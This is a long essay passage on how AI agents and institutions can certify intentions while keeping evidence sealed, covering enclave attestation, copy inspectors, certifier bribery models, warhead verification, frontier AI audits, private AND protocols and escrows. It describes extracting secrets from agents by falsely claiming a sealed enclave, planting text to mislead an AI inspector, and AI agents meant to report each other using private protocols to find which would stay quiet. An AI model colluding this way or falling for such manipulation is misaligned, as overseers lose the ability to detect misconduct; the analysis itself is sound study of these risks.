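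In Stephenson and colleagues' design, the inventor's agent has to speak freely, but it should do so only if it knows it is in an enclave. A language model can learn this only from its input. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play an inventor's agent and scored how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told there was no enclave and 0.45 when they were told there was one. Adding a successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, and three models revealed less. A failed attestation lowered the average to 0.09.

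The models heeded warnings well but made poor use of evidence that they were safe. The rise from 0.30 to 0.45 is also a privacy risk, because someone could get secrets out of an agent by falsely telling it that the room was sealed. Bottazzi and Park only simulated the enclave and the attestations, and newer models may do better. The hospitals could avoid relying on the agent's beliefs by having Turin check the attestation from outside before sending in its agent's files.

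### A copy as the inspector

Lyon and Turin may not find an inspector they both trust. If Lyon's agent is a digital mind, it could send in a copy of itself. The economist Robin Hanson describes this in *Bits Of Secrets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. In his example, someone wants to persuade a friend to skip a party because the friend's ex will be there, but doesn't want to reveal the reason. Copies of both enter a sealed box, where one explains and the other decides. The originals hear only a "yes" or "no", and the box and both copies are erased.

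The friend can rely on the answer because it comes from a mind with the same judgment and interests, but this similarity is a danger to Turin. Before the examination, Lyon's agent could decide to answer "no" whenever Turin's top price for insulin is above €40. The copy would remember this decision, so its answer would give Lyon information about insulin instead of the swap. A yes-or-no answer limits the leak to one bit per examination, while a confidence rating from 0 to 100 could carry more than six bits.

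Hanson points out that the length of the conversation could also carry a message, so the box should always run for the same time. Duddu and He pad their model's answers to a fixed length for the same reason. They also show how risky longer answers are. When asked questions designed to extract secrets, undefended models revealed the secrets word for word in 49 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task. Special training and a second model that checked every answer reduced this to 4 percent or less.

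Turin's agent might also influence the inspector. Hanson worries that a copy inside the box could threaten to harm the other party unless it gives the right answer. He suggests adding an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can declare the result void. If the inspector is an AI, the files it reads could also contain text written to mislead it. Turin needs to study the inspector beforehand to be sure it won't leak anything, but this also lets Turin rehearse ways to fool it. As with test cases, it would help to pick one of several inspectors at random after Turin has committed to its agent, though that wouldn't remove a bias they all shared, such as a preference for agents that write the way they do.

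If the inspector is a mind whose experiences matter, erasing it may be wrong. A commenter on Hanson's post suggested that people who regard both copies as the same person would see the erasure as closer to a memory wipe than to murder. But if the copy becomes a separate person when it enters the box, every examination ends in a death. Advance consent may not be enough, because the copy could change its mind once inside, and letting it out would release the secret. Storing the copy would keep it alive, but it would still hold the secret and someone could steal the copy. According to *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a society of emulated minds, most of them would fear theft because it could lead to torture and slavery. A simple program with no experiences would avoid these problems, but Lyon could then no longer rely on its own judgment, which was its reason for sending a copy.

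## Institutions that certify and keep the evidence sealed

In January 1797 Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wanted to sell an epic poem, *Hermann and Dorothea*, and to learn what it was worth to a publisher, but publishers hid their sales figures. Moldovanu and Tietzel (1998), in *Goethe's Second-Price Auction*, describe his solution. He wrote a price on a note, sealed it, gave it to an acquaintance, Karl Böttiger, and invited the publisher Vieweg to make an offer. If the offer was below the price in the note, Böttiger would return the note unopened and there would be no sale. If it was above, Vieweg would pay only the price in the note. Since a higher offer couldn't raise what he paid, Vieweg had no reason to offer less than the poem was worth to him.

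The note asked for 1,000 talers. Böttiger wrote to Vieweg that he could not bid under 200 Friedrichs d'or, gold coins worth exactly 1,000 talers, and Vieweg offered that amount. Goethe accepted without knowing about the letter. He got his price, which was three or four times the usual rate, but he didn't find out how much more Vieweg would have paid.

Böttiger was supposed to hold the note, so that Goethe couldn't raise the price after hearing the offer, and to keep the price secret. He did only the first. Canetti and colleagues conclude that people often can't assume a go-between is trustworthy, and their cryptographic protocol does both jobs without one. (They call Böttiger Goethe's lawyer, but he was a headmaster in Weimar.) Turin's agent still needs a go-between for questions that require human judgment.

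In *Goethe's secret reserve price*, Zheng suggests why Böttiger talked. Vieweg also learned something about the quality of the poem from Goethe's price. Without that information, Vieweg might have bid too low, and a sale that suited both men would have fallen through. Böttiger stood to benefit from a sale, so he had a reason to leak. Zheng constructs a different scheme where the buyer's best bid is the same whether or not he knows the seller's secret, so leaking it is pointless. The hospitals could get part of this protection by fixing the terms of the swap before the certifier examines anyone, but Turin's top price for insulin would still be worth knowing.

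### What a certifier has to gain

Even an honest certifier has to decide how much to publish. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) found that a certifier without rivals does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard.

Suppose four kinds of agent are equally common. Dealing with a cheat costs a partner €12,000, while dealing with the three honest kinds is worth €12,000, €24,000 or €36,000, depending on how reliable they are. Partners compete for deals, so they pay an agent whatever they expect the deal to be worth. The certifier announces only that an agent isn't a cheat. A deal with a certified agent is then worth €24,000 on average, and partners turn away any agent without a certificate because they assume it is a cheat. Each honest agent will therefore pay almost €24,000 to be certified. The certifier collects nearly €72,000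 from three honest agents, one of each kind, which is almost the full value of their deals. If it published exact grades for a single fee, it could collect at most €48,000, by charging the top two kinds €24,000 each.

This is good for mental privacy, because the certifier profits from telling the public as little as possible. But the honest agents keep almost none of the gains from their commitment. Partners also can't tell a fairly reliable agent from a very reliable one, which matters when the gains from trade are small.

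The certifier could also have made €72,000 by publishing exact grades and charging €12,000, €24,000 or €36,000 according to the grade. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, Pollrich and Strausz (2023) prove more generally that requiring certifiers to charge everyone the same fee doesn't reduce their maximum profit, but makes their certificates less informative. Regulators favored flat fees after the financial crisis of 2007–09 because credit rating agencies had earned more when they gave better ratings. For a certifier of minds, a flat fee also removes the incentive to give better ratings, and tends to keep the published verdict coarse.

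Lizzeri's result depends on the assumptions that agents know their own quality, everyone can see who took the test, and the test result always becomes public, as Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020) explain in *How to Sell Hard Information*. If agents didn't know their quality beforehand, refusing the test wouldn't count against them and the certifier would earn nothing. An agent built on a neural network may well not know its own quality, since it may not know how it will behave later.

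If nobody can see who took the test, the outcome depends on what people expect. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives the example of a plot of land that has a 3/4 chance of being stable, and is worth 1 if stable and 0 if not. If builders assume that every owner buys an engineer's report, the engineer can charge 3/4 for it. If they assume that no owner does, an owner who secretly buys a report gains only 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16. The engineer can't count on earning more than 3/16 from a single report.

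### When a bribe pays better

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) asks when a certifier would rather sell a false certificate than certify honestly. In the model, a new producer arrives each period with a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers discover the quality only after using the product. The certifier charges a fee *p*, and each examination costs it *c*. Only producers with quality above 2*p* find the fee worth paying, so the certifier expects to earn (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) per period.

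A product without a certificate sells for *p*, the average quality of uncertified products, while a certificate of top quality would raise the price to 1. A producer with a poor product will therefore pay a bribe of up to 1 − *p*. The certifier keeps only a fraction *λ* of its value, because bribes often take awkward forms such as consulting contracts. Once buyers catch a false certificate, they never trust the certifier again. If *δ* is the value today of a euro of profit in the next period, the certifier stays honest when

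*λ*(1 − *p*) ≤ (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) · *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

The left side is the bribe, and the right side is all the future profit it would put at risk. Suppose examinations are free, bribes keep their full value, and the certifier charges its most profitable fee, 1/4. The bribe is then 0.75 and the profit per period is 0.125, so future profit must be worth at least six times the profit from one period, which requires *δ* to be at least 0.857. A somewhat higher fee makes honesty slightly easier to sustain because it lowers the largest bribe anyone would pay.

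The model also explains why a producer would pay a certifier instead of building its own reputation. If ten producers take turns selling, each waits ten periods for its next sale, and buyers can trust its word only if *δ* is at least 0.96. A certifier that serves all ten has business in every period, so buyers can trust it if *δ* is at least 0.857. If rival certifiers divided this work, each would have less to lose. Strausz finds that price competition therefore tends to leave only one certifier.

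| | Lizzeri | Strausz |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | One round | An endless series of customers |
| Honesty | Assumed | Depends on future profit |
| Fees | The same for everyone | The same for everyone, but producers can offer bribes |
| Competition | Can lead to full revelation | Tends to end in monopoly |

Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate. If they discovered only one in ten, the certifier's future business would have to be worth sixty periods of profit to keep it honest, which requires *δ* above 0.98. Sealed evidence makes discovery harder. Lyon will notice if the drugs don't arrive, but it won't notice that a certificate was false if the agent happens to behave well this time.

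Reputation gives even less protection against leaks, because they are harder to detect than a faulty certificate, which a broken promise can expose. Turin might overpay for insulin for years without learning that the certifier had told the supplier the most Turin would pay.

### Warheads

This problem is harder in nuclear arms control, where a country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to show that they are real without letting inspectors see how they work. Neither side trusts the other, and any third party allowed to look inside would learn how to build a warhead.

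The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures radiation and shows only a green or red light. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed one to check that a container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but they never put it into use. Inspectors have to worry that a hidden switch could force a green light, and the host that a hidden memory could store the secret measurements. The host won't let the inspectors take the instrument home to examine it after the measurement. A green light also doesn't show whether the plutonium is in a warhead.

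In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a design that produces no secret measurement to guard. It compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, for example one inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. Neutrons pass through each warhead to a bank of detectors, which would normally record a picture of its interior. But the host has secretly loaded the detectors with counts beforehand, so that the preloaded and measured counts add up to the same number at every detector.

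Suppose that number is 1,000. At one spot, a real warhead lets through 300 neutrons on average, so the host preloads 700. At another it lets through 450, so the host preloads 550. If the warhead is real, the inspectors read about 1,000 at both spots. The random variation also reveals nothing about the warhead, provided that the preload varies in the same way as the neutron counts (both follow a Poisson distribution). The total then varies like any Poisson count with an average of 1,000, however much of it came from the warhead. A fake that let through 450 neutrons at the first spot would give a reading of about 1,150, well outside the normal variation.

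The host could try to preload detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host must prepare a set of detectors for each warhead, and the inspectors choose which set goes with which warhead. A set that suits the fake has a one-in-two chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where it would give the wrong total. A host that cheats in five independent rounds has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

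Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they needed no electronics, which could have hidden a switch or a memory. Such a test can have trouble distinguishing isotopes of the same element. To address this, researchers at MIT developed a different method that uses photons, and in 2018 they tried it on mock warheads containing uranium.

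The comparison shows only that two objects match, so if the reference warhead is a fake, its copies will pass. The secret is also safe only while the host is honest, because a mismatch reveals something about how the objects differ. Digital minds are easy to match, since a hash shows whether two files are identical. It is harder to establish that the reference mind keeps its promises, which requires somebody to examine it at least once.

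### Judges and security clearances

Judges have long read secret evidence in private. In an American case involving classified documents, the judge can read them without the defense present, decide what is relevant, and approve a summary for the defense. The judge's salary doesn't depend on the verdict, and a higher court can read the same sealed record.

The procedure fails when the judge doesn't look at the evidence, or sees only what one side submits. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a plane crash from the victims' widows, although no judge had read it. The report, declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment on board. The court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found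 at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications that judges had approved to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

A security clearance is closer to a certificate about someone's intentions. Applicants tell investigators about their debts, relatives, foreign contacts and past drug use. The investigators interview people who know the applicant, and an official decides whether the applicant can be trusted with secrets. The employer usually learns only the result.

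Many American security clearances have rested on poor work, and the government has failed to keep the evidence behind them sealed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, the main contractor for background checks, of submitting at least 665,000 files without a proper review so that it would get paid sooner. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

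### Audits of AI companies

The organizations that evaluate AI models are the closest existing institutions to a certifier of artificial minds. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed their work as of December 2025. Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few also saw some of its written reasoning or some internal documents, but evaluators rarely, if ever, saw a model's internals or training data. They usually had a few weeks at most. Confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, set out what they could see and publish. Philanthropy and the AI companies funded them.

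An arrangement with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, already resembled sealed certification. METR read the full version of a safety document that the public could see only with redactions, and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

Outside evaluators gained wider access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but details that could help attackers or competitors will stay confidential. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI labs have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31.

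More access doesn't make an evaluator independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees.

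Strausz's model suggests that the power to withdraw access is the most serious of these problems. His certifier has a stream of small customers and loses all of them if it lies, whereas an evaluator of frontier AI has a few very large customers and could lose one by telling the truth. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which received $25 million from Enron for auditing its accounts and another $27 million for consulting.

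AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with the company. It also calls for each company to admit several evaluators and let them be open about their access and terms. The ban on other business may have a drawback. When American law separated auditing from consulting after Enron, it removed a way of paying bribes, but Strausz points out that it also reduced the future profits that gave auditors a reason to stay honest.

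Payment could come from insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators would have better incentives, but they don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They also rank audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A certificate based on today's methods would help Lyon learn something about Turin's mistakes if Turin was honest, but it would help much less if Turin was trying to deceive its auditor.

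### A certifier for promises

Suppose an association of hospitals wants to certify agents like Turin's. It could approve several certifiers and pick one at random for each case, as with sealed inspectors, so that Turin can't choose a lenient one. The association should set the fee, since competition on price would reduce the profits that keep certifiers honest.

It could also have two certifiers examine every agent. If each wrongly passes one cheat in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one cheat in a hundred gets past both. If the certifiers tend to make the same mistakes, the gain in accuracy will be small. Two groups of people would also know everything in Turin's mind, which roughly doubles the chance of a leak.

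Random re-inspection exposes less. Let *r* be the share of cases that a second certifier examines again, *V* the first certifier's expected future profit, and *F* the fine for a false certificate. If re-inspection always exposes a false certificate and puts the certifier out of business, a bribe *B* doesn't pay as long as

*B* ≤ *r*(*F* + *V*).

Suppose a certifier is offered a €30,000 bribe and would lose €200,000 in future profits if caught. If one agent in twenty is re-inspected, and so has its mind read twice, a fine of €400,000 is enough to offset the bribe. A larger fine would allow even fewer re-inspections, but only if the certifier could pay it, so the association should make certifiers deposit the money in advance. The second certifier also needs the agent exactly as it was at the first examination, which requires keeping a sealed copy.

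Fines can make certifiers too strict. A certifier that is fined only for passing cheats will reject every doubtful case. Wrongful rejections are harder to notice than broken promises, because nobody sees whether a rejected agent would have kept its word. Appeals are the main way to find these mistakes, so the association needs them to judge its certifiers as well as to be fair to Turin.

An appeal is difficult when the person judged can't see the evidence. In British cases that rely on secret intelligence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the evidence and argues for the person it concerns. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person, who may have an innocent explanation the advocate wouldn't think of. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, were entitled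 to know enough of the case against them to give their advocates effective instructions. Americans who lose a security clearance normally receive a statement of reasons and can appeal within the clearance system, but courts rarely reconsider the decision itself.

Turin knows its own files, so in its case the sealed evidence is the certifier's test cases and reasoning. The certifier can't reveal exactly which invented swap the agent failed, because Turin could then train for it. It could name the part of the promise that failed, such as shipping when stock is scarce, and let an advocate from another certifier inspect the details. A new examiner would then test the same committed agent on fresh cases. Since repeated attempts help cheaters, Turin should get only one appeal per agent, and the record should show the appeal.

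The association can publish most of the test without publishing anything about the agents. Lyon needs to know the exact promise a certificate covers, how the certifier draws its cases, how often it has been wrong, and how many agents Turin has submitted. The unused cases and the agents' detailed results have to stay secret. Product safety certification already works much like this. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) reports that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which award a simple pass or fail, typically keep the exact test results confidential.

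## Revealing an intention only if it is shared

Suppose the hospital in Lyon would like to merge with the one in Turin, but only if Turin wants it too. If Lyon asks and Turin declines, Turin knows that Lyon wants a partner and can bargain harder over the next swap. Lyon's best surgeons may also start looking for other jobs. If Lyon values a merger at 10 and the harm from an open refusal at 5, it should ask only if it thinks the chance that Turin will agree is more than one third. Turin may be making the same calculation, so both may stay silent although both would say yes. Two people who are secretly in love with each other have the same problem, and so do two officials who would each join a protest only if the other did.

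A certifier could ask both sides the question, but it would then know both answers. The hospitals want to learn only the logical AND of their answers, which is "yes" if both say yes and "no" otherwise. The devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem disclose a secret on condition that the other side has submitted the right device, whereas here the condition is itself secret.

### Five playing cards

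In 1989 the cryptographer Bert den Boer showed that two people can compute AND with five playing cards. *AND Protocols Using Only Uniform Shuffles* (Ruangwises and Itoh, 2018) describes the original problem as one in which two people want to know whether they like each other, but neither dares to confess first.

1. Take three black cards and two red ones, all with identical backs. Give each person one red and one black card, and put the remaining black card face down between them.
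2. One person puts her two cards face down to the left of the middle card, and the other puts his to the right. To say yes, they put the red card on the outside. To say no, they put it next to the middle card.
3. Gather the five cards without changing their order. Each person in turn takes the packet out of the other's sight and moves a random number of cards, from none to four, from the top to the bottom.
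4. Lay the cards face up in a circle. If the two red cards are neighbors, both people said yes.

| Left | Right | Row before the cuts | The red cards in the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | R B B B R | Side by side |
| Yes | No | R B B R B | One black card between them one way round, two the other |
| No | Yes | B R B B R | One black card between them one way round, two the other |
| No | No | B R B R B | One black card between them one way round, two the other |

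Moving cards from the top to the bottom turns the circle without changing the order of the cards around it. The last three rows are the same circle with different starting points, and the cuts hide the starting point. The cards therefore look the same whether one person said no or both did.

Each cut must be equally likely to move zero, one, two, three or four cards. Kim and Cetinkaya (2025), in *Confidentiality in a Card-Based Protocol Under Repeated Biased Shuffles*, note that people asked to cut a packet tend to move at least one card because they believe this protects their secret. Suppose the woman on the left always moves at least one, and the man on the right has said no. The row was then R B B R B if she said yes and B R B R B if she said no. If he sees R B B R B after mentally undoing his own cut, she can't have started with that row, so she said no. If she is equally likely to move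 one, two, three or four cards, he can work out her answer this way a quarter of the time. If she cuts twice, the cards never favor one answer by more than 57 to 43. She could also make the cut even by rolling a die, rerolling sixes and treating a five as "move none".

### Who learns what

| Your answer | The other's answer | Result | What you learn about the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | They said yes |
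| Yes | No | No | They said no |
| No | Yes | No | Nothing |
| No | No | No | Nothing |

Anyone who enters "yes" learns the other person's answer, because the result is the same as that answer, while anyone who enters "no" learns nothing, because the result is "no" in any case. Better cryptography can't change this, since it follows from the function being computed.

If Lyon says yes and Turin says no, Turin therefore won't find out that Lyon said yes. Lyon will still know that Turin declined. That is harmless enough for a hospital, but an official who declines to join a protest may not want the organizers to know.

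### Many options at once

Each hospital may have a list of joint projects in mind and want to discover only the ones on both lists. This problem is called private set intersection. Michael Freedman, Kobbi Nissim and Benny Pinkas published an efficient method for it in 2004. It relies on a type of encryption that lets anyone add encrypted numbers or multiply them by known numbers without decrypting them.

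Suppose there are ten possible projects. Lyon wants projects 2 and 5, and Turin wants 5 and 8. The arithmetic is modulo 101. Lyon writes a formula that equals zero only for the projects on its list:

*P*(*y*) = (*y* − 2)(*y* − 5) = *y*<sup>2</sup> − 7*y* + 10.

It encrypts the coefficients 1, −7 and 10 and sends them to Turin. For each project *y* on its own list, Turin picks a random number *r* and calculates *r* · *P*(*y*) + *y* in encrypted form. For project 5, *P*(5) is zero, so the result is 5 whatever *r* is. For project 8, *P*(8) is 18, and if *r* is 4 the result is 72 + 8 = 80. Lyon decrypts the two replies and finds 5, which is on its list, and 80, which tells it nothing because another *r* would have given another number. Turin has seen only encrypted numbers. (With a modulus this small, a random reply could match a project on Lyon's list by accident, so real systems use enormous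 numbers.)

The messages still reveal how long each list is, unless the hospitals pad their lists with dummy entries. By listing a project, Lyon also learns whether Turin wants it, just as a player who says "yes" in the card trick learns the other player's answer. If Lyon lists all ten projects, it learns everything Turin wants.

### Recognizing a fellow member

Sometimes two people want to know whether they belong to the same group. *Secret Handshakes from Pairing-Based Key Agreements* (Balfanz, Durfee et al., 2003) gives the example of Alice, who belongs to a pro-democracy movement in a country with a questionable human rights record. At a meeting she runs into Claire, a stranger, and worries that Claire might work for the secret police. Claire has the same worry about Alice.

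The movement has an administrator who holds a master secret *m*. The administrator gives each member a pseudonym and a secret made from it. If *h*(A) is a public function that turns Alice's pseudonym into a point on a certain curve, her secret is *m* · *h*(A), and Claire's is *m* · *h*(C). A pairing *e* is an operation that combines two points and gives the same result whichever of the two *m* multiplies:

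*e*(*h*(C), *m* · *h*(A)) = *e*(*m* · *h*(C), *h*(A)).

The women exchange pseudonyms. Alice can calculate the left side from Claire's pseudonym and her own secret, and Claire can calculate the right side. They now share a key, and each can test whether the other has it by sending an encrypted number and asking for the next number. Someone without a secret from the movement can't calculate the key. She also can't tell whether Alice was using her credential from the movement or her driver's license, which could be used for the same kind of handshake. An eavesdropper doesn't learn whether the handshake succeeded.

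The administrator distinguishes this from open matchmaking, in which people find each other by entering a shared interest. Balfanz and colleagues point out that anyone can search an open system for air marshals by entering "air marshals".

A certifier could issue such credentials to agents that have passed an examination for a particular disposition, such as keeping pacts with others who keep them. Two certified agents could then recognize each other, but a cheat looking for trusting partners could not identify them. However, the certifier would know who all the certified agents were, and it could use a record of a handshake to trace whose credential was used. An agent's disposition can also change after the examination, so credentials should expire quickly.

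### Escrows in use

Most systems in use rely on a trusted go-between instead of cryptography. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes arrangements in which someone deposits information with an agent who releases it only under preset conditions. In a dating escrow, the condition is that the person you named has also named you. At Yale in 2004, 773 people entered 5,143 "crushes" and the escrow matched 856 couples, so about a third of the crushes were returned. When a Princeton student launched a similar service in 2007, 30 percent of the student body signed up within a day.

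Escrows for settling lawsuits have had mixed results. If a buyer's sealed offer is $100 and a seller's sealed demand is $80, the agent announces a deal at $90. If the offers don't overlap, neither side sees the other's. Ayres and Unkovic report that a company called Cybersettle used a version of this for more than 250,000 cases. Nebraska offered it to people suing for money in its district courts from 2001. Litigants deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled, apparently because the other side never responded to most of the offers with one of its own.

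The article's main proposal is for victims of sexual harassment, who may be unwilling to make the first accusation but willing to join others. A victim could deposit her complaint with an agent who forwards it only if someone else accuses the same person. Unlike the users of a dating escrow, the victims don't know who the other victims are, or whether there are any. Since nobody can see earlier deposits, matching accounts also support each other better than accusations made after the first becomes public.

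Such an escrow can also keep some complaints from being investigated. In a simulation by Ayres and Unkovic, it raised the average chance that a harasser would be investigated from 27.3 to 31.2 percent, but lowered the chance from 10 to 9.5 percent for someone who had harassed only one person. The chance fell because some victims who would have complained openly left their complaint in escrow, where there was no other complaint to match it. The simulation's inputs were guesses collected informally from professors and students.

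The nonprofit Callisto has built an escrow of this kind. Its first version ran through colleges. Once two students had named the same person, it sent both reports to the college, according to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) write that early users were six times more likely to report an assault, though people who seek out such a tool may be more willing to report anyway. Colleges tended to put their reputations first, so in October 2023 Callisto opened a new version to anyone with an American college email address. Survivors enter something that identifies the assailant, such as a social media account. According to Callisto's Rajan, only a lawyer called an options counselor can decrypt an entry, and only after a second person has named the same assailant. The counselor then contacts each survivor separately.

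By the spring of 2025, people on 477 campuses had opened accounts, according to Callisto's *YOU did this! SAAM 2025 Recap* (2025). Callisto also reports some matches among three or more survivors but gives no total, so it is hard to judge how often the matching works.

### The false "yes"

Arrieta and Crivellini Eger note that assailants often enter their own social media accounts into Callisto. If Callisto told them about a match, they could learn that somebody had named them before any complaint reached the authorities. Callisto's counselor therefore checks every report before putting anyone in touch.

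Any AND can be used for this kind of fishing, since anyone who enters "yes" learns the other's answer. Game theorists have studied the problem with a trusted center that collects everyone's answers and announces the result. Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, assume that people want above all to know the correct result, and would also like others to get it wrong. Someone whose true answer is "no" already knows that the AND is "no", so he can enter "yes" and mislead the other person without losing anything. They prove that a small payment to anyone who enters "no" makes answering honestly everyone's best choice. The payment must be small enough that people who mean "yes" would still rather learn the result than enter "no" to collect it. Having the center occasionally announce a wrong result doesn't help with AND.

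The payment can be tiny because misleading others is only a secondary wish in their model. In a follow-up, McGrew, Porter and Shoham add the wish to learn other people's private answers, which can be a much stronger motive. Suppose Lyon has no interest in a merger, but knowing whether Turin wants one would be worth €50,000 to it. Each hospital could pay a deposit that it forfeits if it backs out after a match. If Lyon thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Turin will say yes, it expects to lose only a fifth of the deposit by saying yes just to learn Turin's answer, so the deposit has to exceed €250,000 to deter it. An honest hospital would lose the same amount if it found a good reason to withdraw after a match.

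A settlement escrow goes further by making a match a binding contract, so a buyer who bids only to learn the seller's price may have to buy the goods. This works when price is the only thing left to settle. A simpler deterrent is to limit the number of entries. The dating service CrushFinder allowed each student five names, so entering a name out of curiosity left one fewer for a real crush.

Software agents could also prove that they are sincere. Turin's agent could enter its "yes" with a zero-knowledge proof that its committed state contains a plan to go ahead with the merger, and the protocol would count a "yes" without a valid proof as a "no". The proof would have all the weaknesses of a read-out. Lyon would also need to know that nobody had given the agent this plan just to produce the proof, intending to remove it afterward.

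### Learning first and leaving

When the card players turn over the cards, both see the result at once. Hospitals exchanging messages can't learn their result simultaneously. In private set intersection, the Lyon hospital decrypts the replies first and could keep the result to itself.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that this problem has no general solution. Suppose two parties want to agree on a random bit, 0 or 1, by exchanging messages. At every stage, each needs a default bit to use if the other quits. Before the first message, the two defaults are unrelated, and after the last one they are the same. At some step in between, one party can tell where the result is heading before the other's default reflects it. If it dislikes that result, it can quit and leave the other with the older default. Cleve showed that if honest parties always agree after *r* rounds,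 some cheating strategy shifts the chance of a 0 or a 1 away from one half by at least 1/(8*r* + 2). With 100 rounds, this minimum is about an eighth of a percentage point, and adding more rounds can reduce the bias but not remove it.

For two decades, cryptographers believed that two parties couldn't compute anything interesting with complete fairness, where if one learns the result, so does the other. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can compute AND this way, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The parties first run a joint calculation that gives each of them scrambled pieces of the result, which are meaningless alone. Then they exchange pieces in a fixed order.

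1. Turin's first message gives Lyon the result only if Lyon said no.
2. Lyon's first message gives Turin the result only if Turin said yes.
3. Turin's second message gives Lyon the result only if Lyon said yes.
4. Lyon's second message gives Turin the result only if Turin said no.

Neither hospital gains anything by quitting early. A hospital that said no knows the result anyway, so only the second and third messages matter. If both said yes, Turin learns this from the second message and could refuse to send the third. Under the rules, Lyon treats a hospital that quits at this point as having said yes, so it correctly concludes that both did. If Lyon quits before sending the second message, it hasn't yet learned anything from its "yes", and Turin takes the result to be "no".

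The hospitals could run this protocol once for each project instead of comparing whole lists. However, fairness covers only what the hospitals learn. Turin can learn that both want the merger and then wait for Lyon to propose it in public, so the hospitals may still need deposits or a binding contract.

### Refusers and conspirators

If Turin always takes part and always says no, Lyon learns of the refusal every time it asks. Turin is better protected if taking part is optional and the system enters "no" for anyone who stays away. Suppose Lyon thinks Turin is equally likely to be willing or unwilling, and that either way it takes part in only 30 percent of rounds. After one failed attempt, Lyon should think it 59 percent likely that Turin is unwilling, instead of certain. After five failed attempts, that probability rises to 86 percent. Limiting the number of rounds would preserve some of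 this protection but leave some willing partners unmatched.

Low participation protects refusers but makes matches rarer, so services try to increase it. CrushFinder emailed everyone whose name a student entered and invited them to submit their own crushes. Recipients learned that somebody had entered their name, though not who, and they could start guessing.

People planning something harmful also need to find partners without exposing themselves. A company that proposes price-fixing to a competitor, or an army officer who proposes a coup to a colleague, risks being reported, and that risk protects everyone else. A private AND removes the risk. AI agents that are supposed to report each other's misconduct, as in Duclaux and colleagues' example, could use one to find out which of the others would keep quiet. An escrow agent can refuse to handle such questions, but a deck of cards or a cryptographic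 protocol has no operator who could. The police could still enter a false "yes", much as undercover officers now pose as willing accomplices, but large deposits would make this expensive and proofs of sincerity would prevent it altogether.

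## Proofs that can be passed on and proofs that can be denied

Whoever receives a proof of sincerity can keep it and show it to others. This is an advantage for some promises. For example, if Turin's agent pledges to honor every swap it agrees to, Turin benefits when any hospital in the market can check the pledge, including hospitals the agent has never dealt with.

Alice, the member of the pro-democracy movement, needs a deniable proof, which convinces only the person it is meant for, whereas Turin needs a transferable one, which convinces anyone who sees it. Suppose Alice is a mind that runs as software, and she wants to prove to Claire that she is loyal to the movement. She wants the proof to be worthless to the police even if Claire turns out to be an informer or someone steals Claire's files. Someone who proves that he is in love may also want a deniable proof, though he has less to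 fear.

### How a hash turns a conversation into evidence

Alice can deny a proof made with Schnorr's protocol only if Claire picks the challenge herself, at random. Claire could then have written the transcript without Alice's help, so it persuades nobody else. But a police officer could listen in and pick the challenge for Claire after Alice's first message, and he would then be as convinced as Claire. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) describes attacks like this, in which several hidden verifiers choose the challenge together.

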